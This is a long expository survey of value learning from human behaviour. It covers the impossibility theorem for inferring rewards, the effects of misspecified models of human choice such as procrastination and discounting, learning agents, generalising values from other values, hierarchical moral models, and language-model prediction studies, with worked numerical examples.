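Armstrong and Mindermann extend part of the result to complexity measures that also count running time. They argue that requiring the planner and the reward to be equally complex would exclude the three standard absurd pairs but not mixtures of them. In an introduction to a post by Armstrong on the same theorem, Rohin Shah cautions that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity and doesn't clearly apply to the methods machine-learning engineers use to keep models simple. He still takes it as a sign that those methods would fail too.

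The first premise may also be false, since people may not have a reward function, but this wouldn't make values easier to infer. *Preferences as an instinctive stance* treats attributing preferences to someone as a stance that an observer adopts to satisfy those preferences, whereas the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance" serves to predict behaviour. On the paper's view, the brain may contain no true pair, so an observer has even more need of another standard for choosing one.

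### What a complete record of behaviour leaves out

The alignment researcher Christiano reaches a similar conclusion without the complexity theory. He imagines that we have unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The "easy goal inference problem", as he calls it, is to use this table to find a reasonable approximation to what the person wants, and he thinks it remains wide open.

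Suppose the table shows that the woman takes B when somebody is watching and A when she is alone. She may want to be generous but lapse when she is alone, or she may want the coins but give in to pressure when watched. An assistant choosing for her should take B in the first case and A in the second. The table already predicts her choices perfectly, so a more accurate model of her behaviour can't show which she wants.

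Christiano argues that this makes modelling human error the main part of the problem. An error model separates the parts of someone's behaviour that a machine should copy from the parts it should improve on, and without one the machine can only imitate. He doubts that such a model would be any easier to write than a complete model of human behaviour. Ordinary machine learning can't supply it, because accurate prediction is no evidence that a model has separated the good part of a decision from the bad. He accepts that simple error models are good enough in narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another. His argument therefore doesn't count against a navigation app that learns how much weight a driver gives to time and fuel, but it applies fully to a machine meant to design a city or run a company.

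### Replies to the theorem

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that learning values requires normative assumptions, not that it is hopeless. Normative assumptions are assumptions about what people value or how they go wrong that observation alone can't provide. Most replies accept the theorem and propose a normative assumption.

The most common remedy is to restrict the planners. Requiring a positive rationality parameter excludes everyone in the table who acts against her wishes, and requiring utility to depend only on the payoffs excludes the woman who wants to do whatever she does. The earlier calculation, which put the probability of altruism at 0.77 after one choice, relied on both assumptions. But a wrong planner can lead to wrong values. An observer could try to learn the planner as well, as Shah discusses in an interview with Filan (2020). Armstrong and Mindermann describe work that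 starts with a noisily rational planner and adapts it to a person's systematic errors, although starting near rationality is itself a normative assumption.

Some critics dispute the theorem's relevance instead. *Practical consequences of impossibility of value learning* acknowledges the objection that people can usually tell what others want without difficulty. In the comments on Armstrong's post, one reader notes that when he picks up a kitchen knife, he makes a sandwich rather than stabbing himself. He thinks this is enough to reject the idea that he always acts against his wishes, and that needing some assumptions is no argument against inverse reinforcement learning when so many natural ones are available. Armstrong answers that each such fact rules out one absurd explanation but leaves a great many others, so the list of facts would have to grow until it amounted to a description of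 the right answer. The reader seems right that a few assumptions can rule out many absurd explanations at once. But the sandwich example doesn't help distinguish a generous woman who lapses from a selfish one who gives in to pressure, and an assistant is much more likely to face that question.

If she says afterwards that she regrets taking A, an observer who trusts stated regret can count A as the mistake. *Normative assumptions* objects that people lie, mislead and misjudge themselves. Speech is also behaviour, so the complete policy already includes everything she would say, and a planner that always acts against her wishes could produce false regrets as easily as bad choices. The theorem therefore still applies when the observer asks her, and the observer still needs an assumption, although assuming that people's regrets are usually sincere is much weaker than assuming that people are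 rational.

An observer who knows how someone's brain works has evidence beyond her behaviour, which challenges the second premise. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She calls, either because she wants his money and her cards are strong, or because she wants to flatter him by losing and his confidence suggests that he has the better hand. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this hand, but an observer who knew her algorithm could tell which one she has. She wants the money if the algorithm estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when it is above one half, and she wants to flatter Bob if it estimates the chance from his manner and calls when it is below one half.

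This works only if the observer knows what the parts of the algorithm represent, which is hard to determine for neurons. *Learning human preferences* distinguishes "black-box" knowledge of only inputs and outputs from "white-box" knowledge of the mechanism. *Normative assumptions need not be complex* shows how a short program could use white-box knowledge. The program would scan an agent's code for one component that scores histories and another that acts on the scores, then return the first as the agent's reward. It can be far simpler than the reward it finds. However, it would find no such components in a human brain and would return zero.

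Sometimes even an agent's whole algorithm isn't enough to determine its values. Armstrong describes an agent that presses one button until an outside observer flips a switch, and then presses another. The agent's code is the same whether the switch forced it to act against its preference, released it from a constraint, or changed what it likes.

A brain that evolved for a purpose can malfunction, so another of Armstrong's readers suggests asking whether the switch harms the agent's reproductive fitness. If it does, the behaviour that follows is probably an error. This test may provide useful evidence about the planner, but it gives the wrong answer about values. Christiano expects any principled account of what the brain optimises to arrive at something like reproductive success, yet people who use contraception are not making a mistake about what they want.

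The most promising reply is that people already share the assumptions needed to infer values from behaviour. The theorem applies to human observers too, yet they often agree about what somebody wants and when she has made a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must have a common prior that goes beyond simplicity. *Figuring out what Alice wants* calls the problem "impossible in theory, but doable in practice" because a machine could adopt the assumptions people already share, without anyone deriving them from first principles. Bayesian theory of mind makes one of these assumptions explicit, that people pursue their desires efficiently given their beliefs. LIRAS came fairly close to people's judgements in simple scenes by applying it.

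How far the common prior extends is an empirical question. One of Armstrong's readers thinks people understand each other well only within groups of similar people. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. If one machine learned its assumptions from Americans and another from Indians, they could infer different values from the same actions, and the actions alone would not show which machine was right.

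## When the model of human choice is wrong

In the coin example, one choice of the generous option B raised the probability of altruism from 0.50 to 0.77 with a rationality parameter of 1, but only to 0.54 with a parameter of 0.1. At 0.1, a person chooses so erratically that she takes B 55% of the time if she is altruistic and 47.5% of the time if she is selfish.

When an observer assumes the wrong parameter, more data can make their conclusion worse. Suppose she is altruistic, her true parameter is 0.1, and she takes B on 11 occasions out of 20, about as often as we would expect. An observer who knows the parameter puts the probability that she is altruistic at 0.56. An observer who assumes the parameter is 1 puts that probability at 0.04, because they expect an altruist to take B 88% of the time and a selfish person 27% of the time, and 11 out of 20 fits the selfish person better. After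 a few hundred choices, the second observer would be practically certain that she is selfish.

A model of human choice is misspecified when it differs from how people actually choose. The theorem on unknown planners concerned an observer with no idea how people turn values into behaviour. This section covers how wrong the inferred values can be when the observer has a reasonable idea that isn't quite right.

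### False values from ordinary behaviour

People depart from the standard models in many ways, and each can make them appear to hold a value they don't. Half of the examples in the table come from an AI Alignment Forum essay by the AI researchers Steinhardt and Evans. The film example comes from *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026), and the limited-planning example is adapted from *Human irrationality* (2021). The old office and the locked door are invented.

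| Departure | What the person does | What the observer infers |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Walks to a café, not knowing that it has closed | She wanted a walk |
| Forgetting | Keeps losing her password and resetting it | She likes resetting passwords |
| Habit | Turns towards her old office on a day off | She wants to be near the office |
| Procrastination | Leaves a paper until the last day | She doesn't care about the paper |
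| Limited planning | Takes a small reward nearby because she doesn't look far enough ahead to see a large one | She values the two about equally |
| Learning on the job | Tries every genre of film before finding that she loves thrillers | She likes all genres equally |
| Actions the observer gets wrong | Stays in a room because the door is locked, which the observer can't see | She prefers to stay |
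| Long-term plans | Studies every night for a distant exam | She enjoys studying |

Even recognising an action can require assumptions about the mind. If a pilot hits back at an attacker by reflex, a program that labels video has to decide whether the blow was an action that reflects the pilot's values. Steinhardt and Evans point out that an inverse reinforcement learning algorithm can't learn this from the video, because the video doesn't show the mental process behind the blow.

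In a simulation of procrastination, Alice has nine days to write a paper. Writing it takes 1 unit of effort, and the reward comes later. An agent who plans rationally either writes the paper on the first day or never writes it. One simulated observer assumed that Alice's choices followed a softmax rule with an unknown amount of noise. After she had waited six days, the observer was very confident that the paper was worth less to her than the effort. When she wrote it on the last day, the estimate returned to roughly where it had started, because the observer now attributed her behaviour on all nine days to noise.

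A second observer allowed for the possibility that Alice discounts hyperbolically, meaning that value drops steeply over the first few days of delay and more slowly after that. As an invented example, suppose the effort of writing the paper has a value of $-1$, the reward has a value of 4 and arrives two days after she writes it, and a delay of $d$ days divides either value by $1+d$. Writing today is worth $-1+4/3$, or 0.33, while writing tomorrow is worth $-1/2+4/4$, or 0.5. So every day she plans to write tomorrow. On the last day she can't put it off any longer, and she writes the paper because 0.33 is better than nothing. The second observer never became confident that Alice didn't care.

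A wrong model of human choice can still predict behaviour well. If someone does a boring task for 99 days to achieve a goal on day 100, a model in which she simply enjoys boring tasks predicts 99% of her behaviour. A model that includes the goal could predict all of it, but a few small errors elsewhere would bring its accuracy below 99%. An observer who has only short records of many different people may never see day 100.

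Steinhardt and Evans consider the objection that how a student studies would reveal what she is studying for, so the true model should predict the details better. They answer with an example from language modelling. Linguists expected models that represent the tree structure of sentences to predict the next word better than models that use only the preceding words, but for a long time the simpler models did better. The example shows that a model closer to the underlying mechanism can predict less well, though it doesn't show that the false model of the student would predict better than the true one.

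### What it means for a model to be robust

Let $f$ be the model that the observer assumes and $g$ the one that people follow. Each turns a reward function into a policy. If the true reward function is $R^*$, the observer sees the policy $g(R^*)$ and, with unlimited data, settles on some reward function $R_h$ for which $f(R_h)=g(R^*)$. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, call $f$ $\epsilon$-robust to misspecification with $g$ if four conditions hold:

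1. Whenever $f(R_1)=g(R_2)$, the distance between $R_1$ and $R_2$ is at most $\epsilon$.
2. Whenever $f(R_1)=f(R_2)$, the distance between $R_1$ and $R_2$ is at most $\epsilon$.
3. Every policy that $g$ can produce is one that $f$ can also produce.
4. $f$ and $g$ are not the same.

The first condition matters most because it guarantees that the learned reward function is always within $\epsilon$ of the true one. The second requires the same accuracy when the model is right, and the third ensures that the observer never sees behaviour that the model rules out.

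To measure the distance between two reward functions, Skalse and Abate first remove anything that never affects the ranking of policies, such as potential shaping. They then scale both functions to the same size and halve the distance that remains. The result is 0 if the two rank all policies the same way, 1 if they rank them in opposite ways, and about 0.5 if they are unrelated. Simply subtracting one set of rewards from the other would be misleading, because doubling every reward changes the numbers a lot without changing which policies are better, while tiny rewards and their exact opposites are numerically close even though they rank policies in opposite ways.

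Two years earlier, in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) had asked the stricter question of which errors in the model of human choice still leave the ranking of policies, or at least the best policies, exactly right.

| Assumed model | Errors that leave the whole ranking right | Errors that leave the best policies right |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal choice | None | None |
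| Softmax | A wrong rationality parameter | Any pattern of mistakes in which every action sometimes occurs and the best actions are the most frequent |
| Maximum entropy | A wrong weight on entropy | No simple description |

The softmax row is consistent with the coin example, where a wrong rationality parameter led to the wrong conclusion because the observer considered only two sets of weights. An observer who assumes a parameter of 1, but can choose any weight for each payoff, would infer weights of 0.1 and 0.1 after enough different games. Both are a tenth of the true weights, but they still show that the woman cares equally about herself and the stranger. If the observer fixes the weight on the woman's own payoff at 1, as we did, and lets only the altruism weight vary, the 55% in this game implies an altruism weight of 0.4 instead of 1. The theorem holds for observers who leave the scale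 free, but modellers often fix it for convenience.

The last column of that row shows why systematic biases do more harm than random ones. A softmax model of choice identifies the best action even if people's mistakes follow some other pattern, provided they choose the best action most often. This condition fails for a procrastinator like Alice, who waits on eight days out of nine although writing would be better.

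### Small errors that break the inference

Skalse and Abate proved in 2024 that an almost correct discount rate does not guarantee almost correct preferences. They had presumed otherwise in their 2022 paper. If potential shaping doesn't change a model's predictions, as is true of all three standard models, any error in the discount rate, however small, can produce a reward function at a distance of 0.5 or more from the true one. The same holds for any error in the probabilities of what happens next, if the model's predictions don't depend on how reward is divided among an action's possible outcomes.

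Maya's walk home shows how this happens. Her discount is 0.9 per step, getting home is worth 10 and the park −3, so the street route is worth 2.1 more to her than the park route. Suppose an observer assumes a discount of 0.89. One reward function that fits her behaviour perfectly assigns about −270 to entering the park and 310 to reaching home from it. With a discount of 0.89, these two rewards nearly cancel, and the street route is still worth 2.1 more. With her real discount of 0.9, they cancel less exactly, and the park route, which she usually avoids, is worth 0.8 more than the street route.

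An error about chance outcomes works in the same way. The bus is worth 2 to Maya and walking 2.5, and she gets a seat on the bus half the time. If the observer thinks the chance of a seat is 51%, values of −100 for sitting and 108 for standing make the bus worth about 2, which matches its actual value to her. At the true odds, the same values make it worth 4, more than walking.

Skalse and Abate also prove that no continuous model, softmax included, is robust to small errors in the observed behaviour itself. Someone who chooses B over A 51% of the time slightly prefers B, and someone who does so 49% of the time slightly prefers A. Their rankings are opposite, so the distance between them is 1, but an observer with a few hundred choices could easily confuse the two people. This theorem is less worrying than it sounds because the distance ignores the strength of preferences. A person who is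 almost indifferent loses almost nothing if an assistant chooses wrongly for her in the same situation.

### How likely the worst case is

All these theorems concern guarantees, which a single bad pair of reward functions can break, as Skalse and Abate acknowledge. In Maya's case, the bad pair arises only if an observer attributes to her enormous rewards that happen to cancel. An observer who knows that home is worth 10 and the street 0, and infers only the park's value, makes a much smaller error. With an assumed discount of 0.89, the inferred value is −3.08 instead of −3. Even with a discount of 0.8, it is −3.7.

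A prior that favours small rewards would give similar protection. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the possible reward functions may avoid some of their negative results, but the restricted set must still include the true one. Someone who assumes the park is the only unknown will get a wrong answer if Maya also dislikes the street.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove one pessimistic and one optimistic theorem about how errors in the human model affect the inferred reward. The pessimistic theorem is that, when actions are continuous, the observer can make a very large error even if the person's behaviour is arbitrarily close to the assumed model. Their proof constructs a person who departs from the model at exactly the actions the observer recorded, and they consider this coincidence unlikely in practice.

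The optimistic theorem assumes that the logarithm of the probability of each action is a sufficiently curved, concave function of the reward parameters $\theta$. Roughly, if raising the value of chocolate makes someone choose vanilla less, raising it further must never make her choose vanilla more. If $c$ measures the curvature, $\tilde\theta$ is the observer's estimate, and $\pi^*$ and $\tilde\pi$ are the true and assumed policies, then on average

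$$\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\|^2\ \le\ \frac{2}{c}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\tilde\pi)$$

A more accurate model of the person therefore lowers the upper limit on the error in her inferred values. Hong and colleagues tested this on grid worlds and a spacecraft-landing game, using simulated biases and data from real people. They report that small errors in the model did not lead to large errors in the inferred rewards.

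But the guarantee can be too weak to use. For the erratic woman with the coins, $c$ is about 0.02 and the limit on the squared error in her altruism weight is about 30, while the actual squared error is 0.36. Hong and colleagues also assume that the data determine a single reward function, which the previous section showed to be rare. They describe a simple navigation task in which the concavity assumption fails. Skalse and Abate add that the distance on the left is misleading because it can be small between opposite preferences.

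*Human irrationality* describes an experiment in which simulated people had various known biases, and the observer either knew the type of bias or assumed softmax choice with a rationality parameter of 10. When the observer knew the type of bias, biases sometimes hindered the inference and sometimes helped it. Assuming softmax harmed the inference far more than any differences between the biases did, both in randomly generated MDPs and in a driving task.

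These results are compatible, because Hong and colleagues' reassuring result applies to small errors in the model, and a person who looks only a few steps ahead can choose very differently from what a softmax model predicts. The evidence suggests that in simple tasks with few unknowns, a nearly correct model of choice usually gives nearly correct values. It gives much less reason to trust the standard models with real people, whose biases may not be small.

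### Putting the biases into the model

The most direct repair is to include people's biases in the model of choice. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) takes this approach, as does the observer who allowed for Alice's hyperbolic discounting. Abdel Sadek and colleagues cite the paper among those showing that modelling people's failings explicitly can improve inferences about what they want. The approach helps only with biases that someone has thought to include, so an observer who knows about procrastination would still misread the woman who keeps losing her password.

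In 2019, Shah and co-authors tried to learn the biases from demonstrations across similar tasks. According to Hong and colleagues, Shah's group concluded that this is difficult without prior knowledge, as we would expect from the theorem on unknown planners. Skalse thinks that both approaches can reduce misspecification but never remove it, because removing it would require a complete account of how preferences lead to behaviour, which would answer many of the main questions in psychology and cognitive science.

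A newer proposal deals with something like habit. Evans, Ardon and Ganesh (2025), in *Modelling bounded rational decision-making through Wasserstein constraints*, describe a person who maximises her utility minus a cost for departing from what she is inclined to do:

$$U(\pi)-\lambda\,W(\pi,q)$$

Here $q$ is her prior inclination, $\pi$ is what she does, and $W$ is the transport cost between the two. KL divergence, which some earlier models of this kind used, would be infinite for someone who had always given 20 coins, whether she now gave 18 or nothing.

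The researchers illustrate the idea with data from a public goods game. In each of 20 rounds, four players each had 40 tokens and could put any number of them into a common pot. The experimenters multiplied the pot by 1.6 and divided it equally, so a player got back only 0.4 tokens for each one she contributed. A player who cared only about her own payoff would contribute nothing. Contributions did fall over time, but most contributions changed by less than 5 tokens from one round to the next.

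An observer who assumed softmax choice might take a contribution of 17 as a sign of generosity, when the player may only be moving slowly away from 20. She gains 0.6 for each token she keeps. If the penalty for moving $d$ tokens is $\lambda d^2$, her best step in any one round is $0.3/\lambda$, which is 3 tokens when $\lambda$ is 0.1. Under the simpler penalty that Evans and colleagues mainly use, $\lambda d$, she would instead stay at 20 if $\lambda$ is above 0.6 and drop straight to 0 if it is below.

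So far this is a sketch of how people choose. Evans and colleagues compute the distances for the recorded contributions, but they don't infer anyone's values or train an agent on the model. Self-interest combined with stickiness doesn't explain why players raised their contributions about as often as they lowered them. An observer would also need to know $\lambda$ to infer a player's values, because a sticky selfish player and a generous one can both give 17.

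### Watching someone who is still learning

Someone who is discovering which films she likes isn't yet good at choosing films she'll enjoy, but a standard observer would treat her early experiments as evidence of her tastes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues study an observer who sees such a learner's actions but not her rewards. They consider two kinds of learner. A no-regret learner's average loss, compared with always taking the best action, shrinks to zero over time. A softmax learner applies the softmax rule to her current reward estimates, which approach the true rewards.

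| What the observer wants to learn | From a no-regret learner | From a softmax learner |
|---|---|---|
| Which action is best | Possible | Bound conjectured |
| The softmax choice probabilities that her true rewards imply | Impossible | Bound conjectured |
| The reward of every action | Impossible | Possible |

The positive result for a no-regret learner needs almost no calculation. The observer guesses that the learner's last action is the best one. If the learner's total loss over $T$ steps is at most $f(T)$, the observer's is at most $1+f(T)$.

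The impossibility proof considers a learner who always watches thrillers. She has no regret if she loves thrillers and is bored by everything else, or if she likes all films equally. Her behaviour is the same in both cases, so an observer cannot use any method to work out how she feels about comedies.

A softmax learner reveals more because she keeps choosing second-best options in proportion to their appeal. The observer counts how often she takes each action and inverts the softmax formula to estimate the differences in reward. Suppose a viewer with a rationality parameter of 1 chooses among three genres at random for her first 30 films. After that, she knows her tastes and watches thrillers 70% of the time, comedies 20% and documentaries 10%. The true gap in reward between thrillers and documentaries is $\ln(0.7/0.1)$, or 1.95. The observer's estimate of the gap is about 1.24 after 100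 films and about 1.86 after 1,000. The observer doesn't need to know when she stopped experimenting, but does need a great many films before the early ones stop distorting the estimate.

The existing result already gives some guarantee for the two entries marked as conjectures, at least when the learner faces the same choice every time. If every estimated reward is within $e$ of the truth, the action that looks best can be at most $2e$ worse than the best action. Abdel Sadek and colleagues conjecture a specific bound that they haven't been able to prove.

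The positive result for softmax learners still depends on people eventually following the softmax rule exactly, with a known rationality parameter. The researchers admit that this leaves out bounded rationality, because a person would need perfect estimates of her own rewards to follow the rule exactly. If the viewer settles into watching thrillers out of habit, her choices will stabilise, but the observer will mistake her habit for a preference.

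## Predicting values that behaviour has not shown

People care about far more than they can show in action, so an observer has to predict many of their values from a limited sample of choices. De Font-Reaulx introduces this as the value generalisation problem in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025). For example, most people would hate to find a scorpion in their bedroom, but few have ever had to chase one out. Even an observer with a perfect model of how someone chooses can learn only from the choices that person gets to make.

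He defines a value as an outcome paired with a number for how a person would judge it if she encountered it, so she can value things she has never thought about. The more powerful a machine is, the more of these values it has to predict. A program that picks the next song only has to predict her taste in music, while one that could affect a whole society has to predict how she would feel about events that have never happened.

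Music services already predict what people will like from the habits of similar listeners. De Font-Reaulx doubts that this would work everywhere. Many choices depend on personal circumstances that few others share, and an unprecedented event has no earlier records to learn from.

### Inferring values from other values

His alternative rests on an argument with four premises:

1. People value many outcomes that they never get to act on.
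2. They value many of these because they believe the outcomes would help or harm something they care about more.
3. A learner that knows what someone cares about and what she believes can therefore work out values she has never shown.
4. A simple utility function records how much she values each outcome but not why, so it hides the information this inference needs.

He concludes that value learners should represent how one value depends on another. Bayesian theory of mind infers desires from actions, and he would extend it to infer values from values. He proposes this formula for the value of an outcome $o$:

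$$V(o)=r(o)+\sum_i\text{Impact}(o,x_i)$$

Here $r(o)$ is what $o$ is worth in itself, and each impact is the difference $o$ makes through one of its effects $x$:

$$\text{Impact}(o,x)=\big[V(x)P(x\mid o)+V(\neg x)P(\neg x\mid o)\big]-\big[V(x)P(x\mid\neg o)+V(\neg x)P(\neg x\mid\neg o)\big]$$

In his example, Miriam gets a flu jab. Suppose, with invented numbers, that having flu is worth −10 to her and staying well 0, that she thinks the jab cuts her risk from 30% to 10%, and that a sore arm costs her 1. The impact is −10 × 0.1 + 10 × 0.3 = 2, so the jab is worth 1 to her. But perhaps she doesn't mind flu and wants the afternoon off that her employer gives to anyone who has the jab. If the afternoon is worth 2 to her, the jab is again worth 1. The two explanations give different predictions about everything else:

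| New outcome | Worth if she fears flu | Worth if she wants the afternoon off |
|---|---|---|
| A free nasal spray halves her risk | 1.5 | 0 |
| Her employer offers the same jab after she has become immune | −1 | 1 |
| An outbreak doubles her risk | −3 | 0 |

A learner that had recorded only that the jab is worth 1 could not predict any of these. The outbreak is the clearest example, because Miriam may never be able to do anything about an outbreak and so may never show how she feels about one.

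(The formula needs care when effects form a chain. Suppose 6 of the 10 points that flu costs Miriam come from missing a wedding. If we use the formula for both having flu and staying well, it counts the wedding as a loss from one and a gain from the other, and the jab's impact comes out as 3.2 instead of 2. Fixing the value of staying well at 0 avoids this.)

### Where the argument is weak

If someone loves tigers for their own sake, with no further reason, her other values won't predict it. The approach therefore saves work only if people have few basic values or share most of them. De Font-Reaulx points out that he can confidently predict that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he has never met, wouldn't want a scorpion in his bedroom, because it would threaten his health. But nearly everybody dislikes scorpions, so you could make the same prediction by surveying other people. A harder test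 would use an outcome people disagree about.

Some values persist after the reasons for them no longer apply. Someone who grew up poor may have started saving for security and keep saving long after she is rich. People also inherit values from their parents without learning what they were for. A learner that assumed these values still depended on a reason would wrongly predict that they disappear once the reason no longer applies.

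People can also be inconsistent. Miriam may fear flu, believe that the jab works and still not want it. A modeller can always account for this by lowering $r(\text{jab})$, but if they do so for every mismatch, their formula will fit any set of values and predict nothing. Predicting Miriam's attitudes also requires knowing her beliefs. If she has no idea what a new technology would do, she may have no settled attitude to predict.

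The objection to utility functions applies only partly to inverse reinforcement learning. An MDP already separates rewards from action values, so a learner that included flu among its states could infer that Miriam has the jab to avoid flu. However, potential shaping can move reward from the jab's effect to the jab itself without changing her behaviour, so the learner couldn't be sure what she would do once she was immune. De Font-Reaulx accepts that reinforcement learning has the basic tools to represent such relations. His proposal has not yet been tested in a working system.

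### How a child might learn whom to care about

A learner can also use what people have in common with each other. Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017), in *Learning a commonsense moral theory*, model a child who watches adults make choices that affect other people. The child can't learn separately how much each adult cares about every other person, so it infers how much weight each adult puts on six principles: self, kin, in-group, all people, direct reciprocity (particular people with whom one exchanges help) and indirect reciprocity (members of a wider cooperative community). If $R_j$ is person $j$'s welfare, person $i$'s utility is

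$$U_i=w_{\text{self}}R_i+(1-w_{\text{self}})\sum_{j\ne i}\alpha_{ij}R_j,\qquad \alpha_{ij}=\phi_{ij}+\sum_p w_p f_p(i,j)$$

where $f_p(i,j)$ is 1 if $i$ and $j$ have relationship $p$ and 0 otherwise, and $\phi_{ij}$ is any special feeling that $i$ has for $j$.

Suppose Rosa gives herself a weight of 0.4, kin 0.3, her in-group 0.2 and all people 0.1. She can give up 10 so that someone else gains 20. Her brother is both kin and in her in-group, so his $\alpha$ is 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.6, and helping him is worth 0.4 × (−10) + 0.6 × 0.6 × 20 = 3.2. A stranger from another group has an $\alpha$ of 0.1, and helping him is worth −2.8. A child who has learned Rosa's weights can predict that she would help a cousin from another group whom she has never met, since that is worth 0.8.

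The model is hierarchical, so it learns about individuals and their group together. Each person's weights come from a normal distribution around the group's average, and the child infers both. In simulations with two groups of ten agents, the learner saw 500, 1,000 or 2,000 decisions, mostly by its own family and group. It quickly learned their weights but remained very uncertain about the other group. Even 500 decisions is an average of 25 per agent, so much of this uncertainty arose because the learner mostly watched its own group.

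Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues suggest that the child also forms values of its own, moving its weights towards those of the people it cares about. If it cares three times as much about its mother as about a neighbour, and their in-group weights are 0.6 and 0.2, it settles on 0.5. It also adjusts its principles to fit its feelings for particular people, so a child who becomes attached to an outsider may come to put more weight on everyone.

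This second process can make a learner's knowledge of a group outdated. When a quarter of each simulated generation formed a new attachment to someone chosen at random, impartial principles outweighed loyalty to kin and group after three generations. When people mostly became attached to those they already met often, this shift took about ten generations. The simulations used no human data, so they show only that the mechanism could produce rapid moral change, not how often it does.

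### Group values in the Moral Machine

*A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) applies a similar model to people's judgments on the Moral Machine, a website where visitors decide whether a self-driving car with failed brakes should stay on course or swerve, when either choice will kill somebody. Each session has 13 dilemmas. The model scores each choice by adding up the respondent's weights on 18 features of those it would save, such as being old, female or a doctor. The Bradley-Terry rule then converts the scores into a probability of swerving.

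Eight yes-or-no answers can't determine 18 weights, so the model assumes that each respondent's weights come from a normal distribution for the group. From 10,000 respondents, the researchers drew samples of 4 to 128 people, trained the model on each person's first eight answers and predicted the other five. They compared it with three simpler models:

- one set of weights on the characters, shared by everybody
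- one set of weights on the features, shared by everybody
- separate weights on the features for each person, with no group

The hierarchical model predicted better than all three, and its accuracy rose as the sample grew. The model without a group didn't improve, because it learned nothing about a person from other people's answers. Kim and colleagues plot the accuracies without stating any percentages. They treated each random sample from the whole website as one group, so the test shows the benefit of pooling people's answers, not of knowing their culture.

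Pooling helps when each person has given only a few answers. Suppose that people's weights on saving a child over an adult have a group average of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and that an estimate from one person's few answers is unbiased, with an error variance of 2. The best combination gives two thirds of the weight to the group average and one third to the person's own estimate.

| True weight | Average estimate with the group prior | Mean squared error with the prior | Mean squared error without it |
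|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.22 | 2 |
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 2 |
| −1 | 0.33 | 2 | 2 |
| −2 | 0 | 4.22 | 2 |

Across the group, the prior cuts the average squared error from 2 to 0.67. It makes the estimate worse only for the people with the most unusual values, the 5% or so who are more than two standard deviations from the average. Someone with a true weight of −1 would usually save the adult, but the model predicts that she would save the child. More answers from her would correct this, since her own choices would count for more.

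The model will be wrong about more people if a group contains a minority with quite different values, because it pulls its estimates for the whole minority towards the majority. Separate clusters would help if the learner could find them.

The model also infers some of a person's values from others, by learning which weights are correlated. For example, if weights on infants and pregnant women have the same spread and a correlation of 0.8, the model predicts that someone who values infants one point more than average will value pregnant women 0.8 points more than average. Unlike de Font-Reaulx's method, this doesn't require an explanation of why the weights are correlated, but it can't predict when the correlation would no longer hold.

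A weighted sum may miss part of how people judge such dilemmas. *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* (2019) cites evidence that people apply moral principles as well as weighing outcomes, and adds two principles to a model of the same data. Predicting five more answers on the same website is also a modest form of generalisation, since the dilemmas were hypothetical.

### Tests with language models

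Large language models are trained on a great deal of text about what people value and why, so they might be able to predict, without a modeller specifying any principles, values that a person's behaviour has not shown. *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?* (2024) tested this with World Values Survey data covering 253 questions and about 93,000 respondents.

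Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, trained a language model called Chiron to take some of a person's answers or writing and predict answers that the researchers have withheld. It might use a person's attitudes to family and work to predict whether she thinks cheating on taxes can be justified. Its mean accuracy across 29 domains was 0.504, while leading general-purpose models scored between 0.393 and 0.418. The domains include personality questionnaires and mental-health labels as well as values, so the average doesn't show how well Chiron predicts values.

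Chiron's training data included many other people's answers in most of these domains, so its lead supports the statistical approach that de Font-Reaulx thought had limited reach, at least for questions many people have already answered. Ye and colleagues report that Chiron also generalised to questionnaires they had left out of its prediction training.

General-purpose language models seem to have particular trouble using evidence about one person. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), researchers gave language models 20 examples of a respondent's moral choices and asked them to predict further choices. The examples produced little or no systematic improvement. A small neural network fitted to the same 20 examples was right 82% of the time, or 76% in the version that allowed for indecision. So the examples contained enough information, but the language models failed to use it. The language models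 date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

*Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion* (September 2026) asked six recent models to predict the life satisfaction of 93,901 survey respondents from their profiles. The predictions varied much less than the respondents' answers. Life satisfaction isn't a value, and some of this compression is expected when models are asked for the single most likely answer. If people with a certain profile answer 6, 7 or 8 equally often, a model that minimises its average error will predict 7 for all of them. But anyone who used such predictions in place of people's answers would underestimate how much people differ.

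*Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (2025) reports that written descriptions of a person's values contain more information for predicting that person's ratings than demographics do, and keep at least 70% of the useful information in the examples they summarise. Groups of raters identified with this method also explained differences between raters better than the most predictive demographic categories did. Such groups may therefore suit a hierarchical prior better than groups based on nationality or age.

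People can also mean different things by the same value. In *Taking a SEAT*, Dobrinoiu, Marcu and colleagues (2025) gave a language model examples of how a person had labelled the sentiment, emotion, arguments and topics in texts, then asked it to predict which values that person would see in them. The model predicted better with all four kinds of label than with any one kind or no personal information, though results varied from person to person.

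These studies all check predictions against answers and labels, so they provide little evidence about what people would do, and even less about how they would judge an unprecedented event.

### Whether predicted preferences are the right target

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that even a machine that could predict all of someone's preferences shouldn't simply try to satisfy them. Preferences change and vary with context, people may have no settled preference between very different goods, and some preferences are unacceptable. For example, the Moral Machine's characters differ in fitness and social status. A model might correctly predict that a passenger would save an athlete over someone less fit, but that would be a poor reason to build a car that makes the same choice.

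One proposal is that a system should follow standards suited to its social role, and that everyone with a relevant stake should negotiate and agree on those standards. A general-purpose assistant, for example, would be expected to live up to the ideal of a good assistant.

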